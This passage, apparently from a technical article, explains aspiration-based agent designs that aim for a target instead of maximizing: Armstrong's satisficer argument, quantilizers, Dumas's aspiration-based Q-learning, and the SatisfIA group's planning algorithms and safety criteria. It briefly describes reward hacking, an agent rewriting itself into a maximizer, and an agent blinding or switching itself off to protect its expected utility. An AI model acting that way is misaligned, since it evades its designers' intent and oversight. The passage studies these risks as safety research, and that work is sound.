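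1. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer with the same utility function sometimes takes another one.
2. Expected utility is therefore at least as high with a maximizer at work as with an otherwise identical satisficer, unless others punish an agent for being a maximizer.
3. If the satisficer has a strategy that reaches its threshold, it can also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the strategy to its new self.
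4. If the strategy is complicated and the agent can easily rewrite itself, rewriting is the simpler way.

Armstrong concluded that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless their programmers manage to rule out every variant of this move.

The steps show only that a satisficer may rewrite itself, since an agent whose current plan already meets its threshold has no need to. One of Armstrong's readers, writing as BruceyB, gave an example of a satisficer that does need to. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9, takes part in a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 paperclips or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5. As a maximizer, she would choose the 10 and could expect 9, so she meets her threshold only by becoming a maximizer.

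Other readers replied that if Sally chose a complete strategy before the toss, she could decide to refuse the 9 without rewriting anything. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer. But in this example, refusing the 9 is the only strategy that meets her threshold. A lower threshold of 8.5 would allow her to take either prize.

A satisficer whose utility stops rising at 9 gains nothing by becoming a maximizer, but Armstrong called such an agent a maximizer with a bounded utility function, not a satisficer. He also rejected requiring the agent to permanently keep its expected utility above the threshold. Such an agent could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because no bad news could then lower its expected utility.

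Adding an upper limit to the target changes the argument more than any of these repairs. One commenter suggested an agent that gets a utility of 1 if it expects between 8 and 11 paperclips and 0 otherwise. This agent would avoid becoming a paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot the range. The aspirations used in 2020s designs also have an upper limit, so step 3 as stated fails for them. A version of that step could still apply if an agent found it convenient to build a maximizer for some subtask.

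### Quantilizers and Decision Transformers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as what a person might do in the same situation, ranks them by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to the base probabilities. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), in which Alexander Turner extends his argument about power-seeking to quantilizers, gives a closed formula for the choice, under which no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. With q = 10%, a disastrous action that a person would take once in a million cases comes up at most once in 100,000, even if the agent's utility function rates it highest. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where the choice is very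 likely safe. The same essay raises the question of where a base distribution that people can trust would come from. A small q brings the agent close to a maximizer, while a large q leaves it hardly better than the base distribution.

In 2021, Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer, which takes the desired result as an input. It is a neural network of the type used in language models, trained on recordings of earlier attempts at a task. Each step of a recording contains the state, the action and the return, which is the sum of all later rewards. A person enters a desired return, and the network produces an action that typically went with such a return in the recordings. After each reward, the program subtracts it from the desired return, and the network produces the next action. The SatisfIA group regards this as the existing design closest to its own, although Chen and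 colleagues wanted high scores and generally entered high returns.

The network learns which actions went together with a return, and chance can mislead it. Suppose the recordings of the apple errand contain equal numbers of walks and trips by public transport, always to buy two packs. Every walk yielded six apples, but only two thirds of the trips by public transport did, and the rest yielded none. The successful recordings are then 60% walks and 40% trips by public transport. Asked for six apples, a network that reproduces these proportions would bring home 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2 apples on average, although walking is certain to yield six. The SatisfIA planning algorithms avoid this error by calculating what each action leads to, which requires a model of the task.

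### Why the SatisfIA group gave up the utility function

Quantilizers still need a utility function to rank actions, and the SatisfIA group wanted to do without one. It starts from the premise that the development of artificial general intelligence may be inevitable, for which it offers no argument. It then claims that it might be impossible to find an objective function that such a system could safely maximize, and gives four reasons:

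- **Moral ambiguity.** Philosophers disagree about whether there are any moral truths, so a universally acceptable utility function may not exist.
- **The record of ethics.** People have tried for a very long time to agree on universal values and have not succeeded, which makes success in time for advanced AI doubtful.
- **Specification.** Even if people agreed on such a function, they would have to express it in a form that a machine can compute.
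- **Verification.** Even with the function written down, it might be too complicated for anyone to check that the agent follows it.

These reasons suggest that a safe utility function is hard to find, but they don't show that aspirations are easier to specify. The user still has to choose metrics and limits and may forget something important. However, a forgotten value does less harm if the agent has no reason to push its metrics to an extreme. Moral disagreement also matters less for a household robot than for a system that shapes a whole society.

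The group turned its concerns into working hypotheses, which it asks readers to accept for the sake of argument. The central one is that an agent must never maximize a function of the state or the course of the world. The four reasons and, within their limits, the damage models support this rule. It still allows some optimization. For instance, an agent may maximize the randomness of its own policy, because that is a property of the policy and not of the world.

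The group also hypothesizes that people must hard-code the decision algorithm rather than let it emerge from training, because its properties are then known in advance and perhaps provable. The agent must then have a world model and a separate algorithm that uses it to choose actions, which rules out agents that consist of one large neural network, such as the Decision Transformer. The group doesn't show that anyone can build a capable agent this way. Knowing the algorithm's properties also reveals little about the world model, which may be just as hard to check as a learned policy.

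The group also decided to study planning before learning, so for now it assumes that the agent already has a good enough model of the world. It chose this order because planning is mathematically simpler and textbooks on reinforcement learning also cover it first. The group's own first attempt, with learning agents, had run into problems caused by the learning algorithms rather than the aspirations. Any guarantee that assumes a good model holds only as far as the model is accurate.

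Two of the hypotheses are that the algorithms should come with guarantees and that they should work step by step instead of comparing whole policies, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With 20 states and two actions in each, there are more than a million policies that involve no randomness. The group has results that support these two hypotheses, at least for targets set on averages.

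The hypothesis about safety criteria has the least support. The group supposes that there are generic measures of risk that depend little on particular human values. Examples are how much an action changes the environment, how unusual it is, and how much power to alter the world it gives the agent. The group compares these measures very roughly to caution, modesty and patience, but doesn't argue that an agent that scores well on them would be safe.

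## Hitting one target on average: the algorithms of 2023 and early 2024

The first agents of this kind learned by trial and error. According to his project page, *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning*, Clément Dumas did a two-month internship under Heitzig at PIK in 2023, in the final year of his bachelor's degree. He changed two standard learning algorithms to aim for a given amount of reward instead of the largest amount.

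His internship report, *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023), starts from reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what its designers intended. One example is a boat race in which the agent learned to circle around and collect bonuses instead of racing. Dumas wanted an agent that would not chase reward beyond a set amount. Its return, the sum of the rewards it collects, plays the part of the Total, and the requirement is

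expected return = E,

where E is the target. Dumas calls this agent a satisficer in the report and an "aspiring" agent in the blog post *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning*. The second name fits better, because by Simon's definition a maximizer also counts as a satisficer.

A reader of the post worried that a powerful agent might go to unreasonable lengths to maximize the probability of harvesting exactly X apples. The project replied that the agent has no such goal, because only the average over many trials counts.

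Other researchers had already built satisficing learners, but with a threshold and no ceiling. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes a rule of this type for choosing repeatedly among a few options. The rule scores each option by multiplying the share of past trials in which the agent chose it by its average reward minus the aspiration level, and the agent picks the option with the highest score. Suppose the level is 0.5, and the agent has chosen option A in 80% of trials, with an average reward of 0.6, and option B in 20%, with an average of 0.7. A scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and B scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the agent stays with A. With a level of 0.8, both scores are negative, but B's is closer to zero, so the agent switches to B. The rule finds a good enough option quickly, but it doesn't discourage the agent from collecting more than enough. Dumas noted that some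 of the earlier work had used satisficing as a way to maximize rewards.

### A fixed position between worst and best

Dumas built on Q-learning, an algorithm from the early 1990s. The agent keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the return it will get if it takes that action. After each step, it compares the old estimate with a new one,

y = r + highest Q in the next state,

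where r is the reward it has just received, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards y. In the apple errand, suppose the estimate for walking to the market is 4 and the best estimate at the market is 6. Walking brings no apples by itself, so y is 6, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate for walking rises to 4.2. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, so that it keeps exploring.

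Dumas replaced the highest Q in this formula with a value between the lowest and the highest:

lowest Q + λ × (highest Q − lowest Q).

The number λ, which he calls the local relative aspiration, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the agent is an ordinary maximizer, and at 0 it collects as little reward as possible. The agent takes an action whose estimate equals the intermediate value. If there is none, it chooses randomly between the actions with the nearest estimates below and above, with probabilities that make the average estimate equal that value. Another intern proved that the estimates converge for every λ.

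This agent is easy to train, but the user can't tell from λ what return to expect. With λ = 1/2, the apple errand should bring home three apples, halfway between 0 and 6. At the market, the agent aims halfway between one pack and two, which is 4.5 apples. At home, walking is then worth 4.5 and staying 0, so the agent aims for 2.25. The reduction compounds because the agent aims for the middle twice, first when it decides whether to go and again when it decides how much to buy. In Dumas's own example, the expected return is 20λ², so λ = 1/2 yields a quarter of the maximum instead of half.

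The relationship is a straight line only if actions affect the immediate reward and not the next state. In other tasks, the user would have to train agents with many values of λ to find the one that gives the desired return. The only certainty is that an agent with λ below 1 does not maximize, and Dumas pointed out that it might still come close enough to maximizing to try to exploit the reward.

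A fixed λ also makes behaviour more random than necessary. For example, an agent that should end up with one apple might be able to buy either none or one on each of two days. It could buy one on the first day and none on the second by using λ = 1 and then λ = 0. With the same λ on both days, it has to toss a coin each time, and half the time it ends up with no apples or two.

### Passing the target on

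Dumas therefore gave the agent the target itself and looked for a rule to update it after each step. Subtracting the reward just received, as the Decision Transformer does, can make the agent miss its target on average. Dumas calls this rule the hard update and gives an example. An agent with a target of 10 takes an action that leads to one of two states with equal probability. In the first, it has already received 15, which leaves a target of −5, and it can't give back the excess. In the second, it has received 1 and goes on to collect the remaining 9, for a total of 10. Its average is 12.5, and to average 10 it would have had to finish with only 5 in the second state.

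A good update rule must satisfy two conditions. The new targets plus the rewards received must average out to the old target, which Dumas calls consistency. Each new target must also lie between the lowest and highest returns the agent can still achieve, which he calls feasibility. The hard update satisfies only consistency.

His solution, aspiration rescaling, keeps the target's relative position within the range of achievable totals. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of two states. In the first, the agent can still collect anything from 0 to 10, and in the second, anything from 0 to 20. The average range is 0 to 15. A target of 12 is 80% of the way up that range, so the agent aims 80% of the way up the range in whichever state it reaches, which is 8 in the first and 16 in the second, for an average of 12. Under the hard update, the target would stay at 12 in both states,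 but the agent could get at most 10 in the first, so the average would be at most 11.

To find the relative position, the learning agent needs three estimates for each action. One is the return it expects if it follows its own policy afterward. The other two are the returns it expects if it takes the highest-valued or the lowest-valued action in the next step and then goes back to its policy. It can't derive the last two from the first without knowing how likely each next state is, so it has to learn all three together.

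Dumas also built versions that use a deep Q-network (DQN), in which a neural network replaces the table and estimates Q for states the agent has never visited. He added a parameter μ that smooths λ from one step to the next, to keep the agent from swinging between maximizing and minimizing.

### The experiments of 2023

Dumas tested the neural-network versions in three simple environments:

- **Iterated multi-armed bandit.** The agent chooses one of several "arms" in each of a fixed number of rounds. Each arm pays its own average reward plus random noise. The agent observes only which round it is in.
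- **Boat racing.** The agent moves around a small grid. It gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 point for any other move.
- **Empty grid.** The agent has to reach a goal square in the opposite corner of an empty room. The reward comes only at the end and is 1 minus a penalty of up to 0.9 for the time taken. An agent that never arrives gets nothing.

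He rescaled all rewards so that the maximizing policy has a return of 1. Unless he stated otherwise, each result is the average of ten training runs with 100 test episodes each.

The agents with a fixed λ behaved as the theory predicts. In the bandit, where the choice of arm doesn't affect later rounds, the return rose linearly with λ. In boat racing, it seemed to rise with the square of λ. The curve for the empty grid also looked roughly quadratic, but it was noisy and dropped at λ = 1, where the agent should have done best. At that setting the agent is an ordinary DQN, which was unstable in this environment, and Dumas had no time to tune it.

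Aspiration rescaling did worse than the hard update, although only rescaling comes with a proof. Early in training the estimates were wrong, so the rescaled targets were wrong too. As the agent explored less, it got stuck in a poor strategy and missed its target. In the bandit, the agent underestimated what it could still achieve.

Dumas tried to correct this by adjusting the old target by the difference between the rescaled target and the estimate for the chosen action, instead of replacing it. This introduced another error. While the estimates were still small, almost any target exceeded them, so the agent chose the highest-reward arms at the start of each episode. Later in training, it began to avoid reward towards the end of each episode to make up for the excess, and its average return fell. Even if such an agent reaches the right average, it does so through the kind of extreme behaviour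 that the target was supposed to prevent.

To compare the two update rules, Dumas introduced a parameter ρ that blends them, from 0 for the pure hard update to 1 for pure rescaling. For each combination of ρ and μ, he trained agents on ten targets and measured how far their average returns were from those targets. A small ρ was crucial for good results, while the effect of μ was hard to predict.

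His explanation is that ordinary Q-learning only has to rank the actions correctly, while rescaling needs accurate estimates. Suppose all estimates in the apple errand are half their correct values. A maximizer isn't affected, since walking and buying two packs still has the highest estimate. But an agent with a target of 3 estimates that 3 is the most it can get, so it walks to the market, buys two packs and comes home with six apples. With the hard update, such errors matter less in longer tasks, because an agent that has collected too much can stop collecting.

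Dumas tested this explanation with a design he developed at the end of the internship. He first trained two agents, one with a lower fixed λ and one with a higher, and used their estimates as the ends of the range for rescaling. The proof of consistency still holds because it works for any pair of bounds that enclose the agent's own estimates. The two agents can also learn independently, and the user can change the target without retraining them.

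After 100,000 training steps in the bandit and in boat racing, both agents had settled on their final policies, but their estimates were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling had caught up with the simpler hard update, whose results had not changed. This supports the explanation, since the extra training helped only the rule that depends on accurate estimates.

In the empty grid, the new design also did poorly. Dumas suspected, but didn't test, that the two agents had learned about different parts of the room, because the lower one mostly stayed in its starting corner while the higher one headed for the exit.

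He concluded that the results were promising in bandits, but that the implementation was not stable enough to replace a maximizing agent. The experiments measured only whether the agents hit their targets. They didn't test the idea behind the project, that an agent with a modest target does less harm when the reward is a poor proxy.

### From learning to planning

The call for volunteers for the 2024 round of AI Safety Camp, *AISC project*, still announced learning algorithms, "mostly variants of Reinforcement Learning". By spring 2024, Heitzig had switched to planning with a known model. Besides the trouble with the learning algorithms, *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* names outside influences, including discussions at VAISU 2023, an online AI safety meeting, and at FAR Labs, a shared workspace for safety researchers, and comments from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.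 It also names the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal by the researcher davidad, which the group counts among the approaches that aim for AI systems with provable safety properties.

Heitzig took planning algorithms for maximizers from an online textbook on models of agents and adapted them to aspirations. According to the group, this worked much better. The 2023 results suggest that this is because an agent that knows how likely each next state is can calculate the highest and lowest achievable Totals exactly. It doesn't need to explore or learn three sets of estimates that disturb each other while they are still wrong. However, the agent is still sensitive to errors in its model of the environment.

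### The algorithm of April 2024

*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* describes an agent that receives tasks one at a time. For each task, it derives a small model with finitely many states from its general knowledge. Each state includes the time, so the agent can never return to an earlier state. The goal is to make the expected Total equal a value E.

Before it acts, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected Totals it could still achieve from each state and after each action. It starts at the end of the task, where both are 0, and works backwards:

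highest(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [change in the metric + highest(s′)]

highest(s) = the largest highest(s, a) among all actions a

The agent calculates the lowest values in the same way, with "smallest" in place of "largest". A maximizer also calculates the highest values this way, but it then takes the action with the highest value, whereas this agent uses the numbers only to find out what is possible.

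For the apple errand, the results are:

| Position | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| At the market, buy one pack | 3 | 3 |
| At the market, buy two packs | 6 | 6 |
| At the market, before choosing | 3 | 6 |
| At home, walk | 3 | 6 |
| At home, take public transport | 2 | 4 |
| At home, stay | 0 | 0 |
| At home, before choosing | 0 | 6 |

The range for public transport is lower than the range at the market because the agent gets there only two times out of three.

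The agent then repeats six steps until the task ends:

1. It sets a target for each action. If the current target E lies within the action's range, the action's target is E. Otherwise, it is the nearest end of the range. This is called clipping.
2. It picks an under-achieving action, whose target is at most E, and an over-achieving action, whose target is at least E.
3. It calculates the probability p with which a mixture of the two hits E. If the lower target is E₋ and the upper one E₊, then p = (E − E₋) / (E₊ − E₋).
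4. It chooses the over-achieving action with probability p and the under-achieving one otherwise.
5. It carries out the chosen action and observes the new state.
6. It sets a new target at the same relative position in the new state's range that the action's target had in the action's range.

If E is feasible, suitable actions for step 2 always exist, because some action can reach E or higher and some action can reach E or lower. Step 6 is the rescaling rule from the internship, now with exact numbers.

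### Two ways to average 2.5 apples

With a target of 2.5 apples, clipping gives the three actions available at home these targets, marked with asterisks:

```
expected apples   0     1     2     3     4     5     6
target                           v
stay at home      *
public transport              [--*--------]
walk                                *-----------------]
```

The agent may pick staying at home as the under-achieving action and walking as the over-achieving one. Their targets are 0 and 3, so it walks with probability 2.5/3, or 5/6. Walking always gets it to the market. Its target of 3 was at the bottom of the range for walking, so its new target is the bottom of the range at the market, also 3, and it buys one pack. The average is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

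If the agent picks public transport as the over-achieving action instead, it needs no lottery at home, because the action's target is exactly 2.5 and so p is 1. This target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the agent reaches the market, it aims a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75, so it buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. If the bus or train is late, the agent returns home and its new target is 0, the only Total still possible. The average Total is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

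The target rises from 2.5 to 3.75 on arrival because the lucky trips have to make up for the unlucky ones. Under the hard update, the target would still be 2.5 at the market, since the agent has received no apples yet. The closest option would be one pack of 3, so the agent would average only 2/3 × 3 = 2 apples.

Both actions can also have the same target. With E = 3.5, walking and public transport each have a target of 3.5, so the agent can choose between them with any probability, and Heitzig, Dima and Fischer use a coin toss. An agent that walks still has a target of 3.5 at the market. One that takes public transport aims for 5.25 if it arrives, which again gives an average of 2/3 × 5.25 = 3.5.

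### The guarantee and its proof

The theorem states that the algorithm makes the expected Total exactly equal to E if the model correctly predicts the transitions between states and E lies within the range of the initial state. The proof also assumes that the model is finite and has no cycles. The authors expect they could relax these last two assumptions with some extra work.

The proof works backwards from the end of the task, like the calculation of the ranges. At the end, the only feasible target is 0 and the Total still to come is 0, so the target is met. For any earlier state, we can assume that the algorithm meets its target from every later state. It remains to show that neither the choice of an action nor the move to the next state changes the average.

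The choice of an action doesn't, because the agent calculates p so that the mixture of the two actions averages E.

For the move to the next state, let λ be the relative position of the action's target within its range. Whichever state comes next, the agent aims for lowest(s′) + λ × (highest(s′) − lowest(s′)). Since λ is the same for every next state, the average of these targets, plus the average change in the metric, is

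lowest(s, a) + λ × (highest(s, a) − lowest(s, a)),

which is the action's target. This would fail if λ depended on what happened after the action.

The agent never updates its target using the change it actually observes. This may seem counterintuitive, but the ranges already include the expected changes. Suppose a pack is equally likely to contain two or four apples, and the model records only the average of three. The agent won't make up for a pack of two, but the shortfalls and surpluses cancel out over many trips.

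A user sees the average only over many tasks. In the discussion of the 2023 post, the project replied that an agent would meet its goals on average over many environments if chance events were sufficiently independent and returns were bounded. Averaging would not help an agent that had the same bad luck in every task.

The guarantee fails if the model is wrong. Suppose public transport arrives in time with probability 1/2, not 2/3 as the model assumes. The agent still aims for 3.75 apples at the market, but averages 1.875 instead of 2.5. The mixture of walking and staying at home still averages 2.5, because it doesn't depend on public transport. The two plans are equally good by the theorem, although the first is far more exposed to errors in the model.

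### How clipping can bring back extreme behaviour

Clipping keeps the Total from varying more than necessary. The agent could instead rescale the target to each action's range in step 1, as it does in step 6. In the task with two days and one apple, the ranges are 0 to 1 after buying nothing on the first day and 1 to 2 after buying one apple. Rescaling would set targets of 0.5 and 1.5, so the agent would toss a coin on both days, and half of the time it would end up with either no apples or two. With clipping, both actions have a target of 1, and the agent always ends up with one apple.

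The disadvantage appears when the target lies outside an action's range. The action's target is then set to an end of the range, and an agent that takes the action behaves like a maximizer or a minimizer for the rest of the task. Suppose the target in the errand is 5 apples, and the options now include a delivery service that always brings 6. The agent might choose with equal probability between public transport, whose target is clipped to 4, and the delivery service. If it takes public transport, it must then buy the maximum of 6 apples at the market to make up for the trips that fail.

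One suggested remedy, which resembles Dumas's two bounding agents, is to take the ends of the ranges from two more moderate policies instead of the maximizing and minimizing ones. An agent at the end of its range would then still behave moderately, but it could guarantee a smaller range of targets. Later versions replace the single value with an interval or, in the work of Dima and colleagues, with a region for several metrics at once.

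### The climate lottery

A single lottery at the start between the maximizing and minimizing policies gives the same guarantee. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer reject it because it would be "catastrophic for safety".

Suppose an agent tasked with restoring the pre-industrial climate could cool the planet to an average of −10°C or heat it to 40°C, and the target is 14°C. To meet the target on average by randomizing between these two extremes, the agent must cause a runaway greenhouse effect with probability (14 + 10) / (40 + 10), or 48%, and an ice age with probability 52%. The expected temperature is then exactly 14°C, but neither outcome produces that temperature.

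The agent could also draw lots at every step between the action with the highest achievable Total and the one with the lowest. Some fixed probability gives the right average, because the expected Total changes continuously with the probability and covers the whole range. The authors don't know how to calculate that probability in practice. Over many steps, the extremes might largely cancel and leave a moderate final temperature, but the agent would still take an extreme action each time. The authors also suspect that its behaviour would fluctuate more and be harder to predict than if it drew lots only once.

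For a target of 2.5 apples, the single lottery and the two plans from the new algorithm lead to these probabilities:

| Plan | 0 apples | 3 apples | 6 apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery between the lowest and the highest policy | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 |
| Stay at home or walk | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 |
| Public transport | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

All three plans average 2.5 apples, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over another. The new algorithm's advantage is that it can take intermediate actions, but step 2 doesn't specify which ones it picks. If one available action irrevocably started an ice age and another a runaway greenhouse effect, the algorithm as stated could pick those two and reproduce the climate lottery.

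A reader of the April post summarized the method as a random combination of policies above and below the target, and added that these policies should come from some "mostly safe" distribution. The reader argued that policies selected for being as close to the target as possible might themselves involve optimizing for it. The authors agreed with the summary. The basic algorithm has no "mostly safe" distribution, and its proof works for any pair of actions that step 2 allows.

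## Choosing the safer way to meet a target

The basic algorithm leaves open which two actions the agent mixes. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* mentions two ways to narrow this choice: picking actions at random and adding criteria that limit the agent's impact. The group later combined the two, starting from the observation that usually only one policy maximizes a function, while many meet a target.

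### How many policies meet a target

If we ignore public transport for now, a policy for the apple errand consists of the probability w of walking to the market and the probability q of buying two packs there. Every policy is a point in a square, and its expected Total is 3 × w × (1 + q).

```
   q
 1.00  ..........---*--..............M
 0.75  ...........---*---.............
 0.50  .............----*---..........
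 0.25  ................----*----......
 0.00  ....................-----*-----
       0             0.5             1   w

 M  the maximum, 6 apples
 *  exactly 2.5 apples
 -  between 2 and 3 apples (including *)
```

The maximum is a single corner of the square. The policies that average exactly 2.5 apples form a curve, which has no area. Those that average between 2 and 3 apples form a band that covers about 23% of the square, and even those between 2.4 and 2.6 cover nearly 5%.

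The same holds for larger tasks. If a policy has d independent probabilities, the space of all policies has d dimensions. The maximizing policies usually form a single point in this space. The policies that meet an exact target for the average form a set with d − 1 dimensions, which has no volume. If the target is an interval, the set has all d dimensions and a positive volume. For a task with 20 states and two actions in each, d is 20, so the three sets have 0, 19 and 20 dimensions.

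The group concludes that the agent has a lot of freedom it can use for safety. The group also concludes that a target interval is better than an exact target value, because hitting an exact value requires a very precise policy, and such policies may be dangerous in unforeseen ways. In almost all real tasks, a little leeway would make no difference to the user.

The argument shows that the agent has options, but not that many of them are safe. If most ways to reach the target are harmful, the band could be wide and only a tiny part of it safe. The group doesn't assume unsafe policies are rare, so it wants explicit safety criteria instead of a purely random choice.

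### An interval as the target

The algorithm for intervals follows the same steps as the basic one. Let m be the midpoint of the current target interval.

1. For each action, the agent finds the interval closest to the current one that fits into the action's range. It is as wide as the current interval, or as wide as the action's range if that is narrower.
2. The agent picks an under-achieving action, whose interval has a midpoint m₋ of at most m, and an over-achieving action, whose interval has a midpoint m₊ of at least m.
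3. It chooses the over-achieving action with probability p = (m − m₋) / (m₊ − m₋) and the under-achieving one otherwise.
4. Once it observes the new state, it moves both ends of the action's interval to the same relative positions in the new state's range.

If the model predicts the transitions correctly and the interval lies within the range of the initial state, the expected Total falls into the interval. The proof is the same as for a single value, except that no action's interval may be wider than the current one. A mixture of two intervals is at most as wide as the wider of them, so the mixture is no wider than the current interval. It also has the same midpoint m, so it lies within the current interval.

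Using an interval as the target also reduces the clipping problem. In the errand with a delivery service that always brings six apples, an agent with a target of exactly 5 had to buy two packs at the market if it took public transport. With a target of 4 to 6, the interval for public transport is 2 to 4, with a midpoint of 3, and the interval for delivery is just 6. The target's midpoint is 5, so the agent orders delivery with probability (5 − 3) / (6 − 3), or 2/3. If it takes public transport and arrives, its new interval is 3 to 6, and it buys two packs only half of the time. The average number of apples is 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 6 = 5.

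As in this example, the average is always exactly the midpoint of the interval, because both the choice of actions and the rescaling in step 4 preserve it. A user who asks for 2 to 3 apples gets 2.5 on average, so all the policies this algorithm can produce lie on the curve in the diagram, and the rest of the band stays unused. This is useful for instructions such as "at least 3 apples", which in the errand becomes an interval from 3 to 6. The agent then aims for 4.5, although the instruction would allow it to maximize. In their later version, Dima and colleagues use some of the rest of the band by letting the targets shrink from step to step, which gives the agent more freedom in mixing actions.

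The group also considered replacing the guarantee with a reward for keeping the average close to a value. It compared this choice to one in statistics, where some people want the estimate with the smallest typical error and others insist on one that is correct on average. Such a reward might be acceptable for some tasks, but the group kept the interval for tasks where the user wants a guarantee.

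### Scores for a single step

The group first tried three simple scores, which the agent can calculate from numbers it already has. Each lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better.

**Squared deviation of aspiration** measures how far an action's target is from the current target:

((action's target − current target) / (highest − lowest achievable Total))²

This score concerns performance. If both candidate actions have targets close to the current target, the choice between them adds little variation to the Total. In the errand with a target of 2.5, public transport scores 0, walking 0.007 and staying at home 0.17.

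**Squared extremity of aspiration** measures how close an action's target is to either end of the action's range:

4 × (r − 1/2)²

Here r is the target's relative position in the range. The score is 0 in the middle and 1 at either end, where an agent has to maximize or minimize for the rest of the task.

**Squared extremity of Delta** has the same form, but r is the relative position of the action's expected change in the metric (the "Delta") between the smallest and largest changes available in that state. It measures how extreme the action itself is.

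The group tested these scores by hand on a small task in which an agent has seven days to come home with fourteen apples. Each day it can harvest up to six apples or eat up to six. An obvious moderate plan is to harvest two a day.

The squared deviation hardly helps. On the first day, the agent can still reach fourteen apples after any of its 13 actions, so all of them score 0. It may then fall so far behind that it has to harvest six apples a day at the end. The other two scores do distinguish between the actions on the first day:

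| Harvest on day 1 | Extremity of aspiration | Extremity of Delta | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

An agent that always takes the action with the lowest score behaves as follows over the week:

| Score to minimize | Harvest from day 1 to day 7 |
|---|---|
| Extremity of aspiration | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Extremity of Delta | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
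| Sum, as the group calculated it | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more apple on one of the last days |
| Sum, with the scores scaled as defined | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, then 4 and 5 in either order |

With the extremity of aspiration, the agent harvests as much as it can at first, because this keeps the target closer to the middle of the range of totals it can still reach. After a harvest of six, it can still end anywhere between −30 and 42 apples, and the middle of this range, 6, is closer to the target of 14 than the middle after any smaller harvest. With the extremity of Delta, only today's harvest counts, so the agent puts off harvesting until it can't wait any longer. The two scores lead to opposite plans, though each plan includes two days of maximum harvest.

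The group concluded that adding the two distances doesn't help either, because the agent still starts by harvesting six apples. But the group added the plain squared distances, (14 − a)² + a² for a harvest of a apples, which gives 100 for six apples and 106 for five. Its own definitions first divide each distance by the width of the relevant range. With this scaling, the agent starts by harvesting nothing and never harvests more than five apples in a day. Whether the sum fails therefore depends on how its two parts are weighted, and the example gives no reason to prefer one weighting.

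The group blames the failures on the scores, which all cover only one step. Adding up the squared harvests over the whole week would give 76 for each of the first two plans in the table and 28 for two apples a day. An agent that considers only today can't make this comparison, because the penalty for resting now appears on later days. The group leaves open whether harvesting six apples is dangerous. In the example, it merely stands for an extreme action.

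### Disordering potential

The group therefore turned to criteria that the agent calculates backwards from the end of the task, the same way it calculates the ranges of achievable Totals. Some concern the worst the agent could do, and others concern what it will probably do.

Disordering potential belongs to the former. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if something inside it failed. The unit of unpredictability is Shannon entropy, which is 0 if only one future is possible and log n if n futures are equally likely. Dima and colleagues relate the criterion to fail safety and, more loosely, to power-seeking. With H for the disordering potential, the recursion is

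H(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [−log(probability of s′) + H(s′)]

H(s) = log(sum over all actions a of exp(H(s, a))),

and H is 0 at the end of the task.

At the apple market, the agent has two actions with certain results. Each has H = 0, so the market has H = log(1 + 1) = log 2, or about 0.69. This is the entropy of a fair coin toss, the most unpredictable way to choose between one pack and two. At home, staying put leads to one certain future and scores 0. Walking always leads to the market and scores 0.69. Public transport adds 0.64 for the uncertainty of the trip and reaches the market two times out of three, so it scores 0.64 + 2/3 × 0.69 = 1.10.

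To calculate these numbers, the agent works out the most chaotic policy available, although it never carries it out.

The criterion does not depend on what the possible futures are like. A room with two levers, one that does nothing and one that causes a catastrophe, has a disordering potential of log 2, the same as the apple market. The recursion also counts the agent's choice of action as disorder even if the choice has no effect. A panel with ten buttons that all open the same door has a disordering potential of log 10, although the next state is certain. Both problems come from trying to measure risk without reference to human values.

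### Change, variance and habit

The other criteria that look ahead depend on the agent's own policy.

**Distance between the final and the initial state.** The agent estimates how much the world will differ, on average, between the start and the end of the task. The estimate still depends on human judgement, because someone first has to define the distance between two states, including how a broken vase compares with an empty fridge. The measure also leaves out damage that the agent causes and repairs along the way.

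**Variance of the Total.** A low variance means that single results stay close to the average. For one metric, the agent first calculates the average of the squared Total,

M(s, a) = average over next states of [δ² + 2 × δ × (expected Total still to come) + M(s′)],

where δ is the change in the metric on the way to the next state and M(s′) averages M over the actions the agent may take there. It then subtracts the square of the expected Total. In the errand with a target of 2.5, the variance for public transport is 10.5 − 6.25 = 4.25. For the lottery between staying at home and walking, it is 7.5 − 6.25 = 1.25. The one-step score for deviation ranked these the other way round, because it gave public transport a perfect 0 and took no account of the missed trips.

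**Divergence from a default policy.** If the designers have a record of how people or other agents do similar tasks, the agent can prefer actions that are common in it. Dima and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. An action's score for the current step is

log(estimated probability that the agent takes the action / its probability under the default policy),

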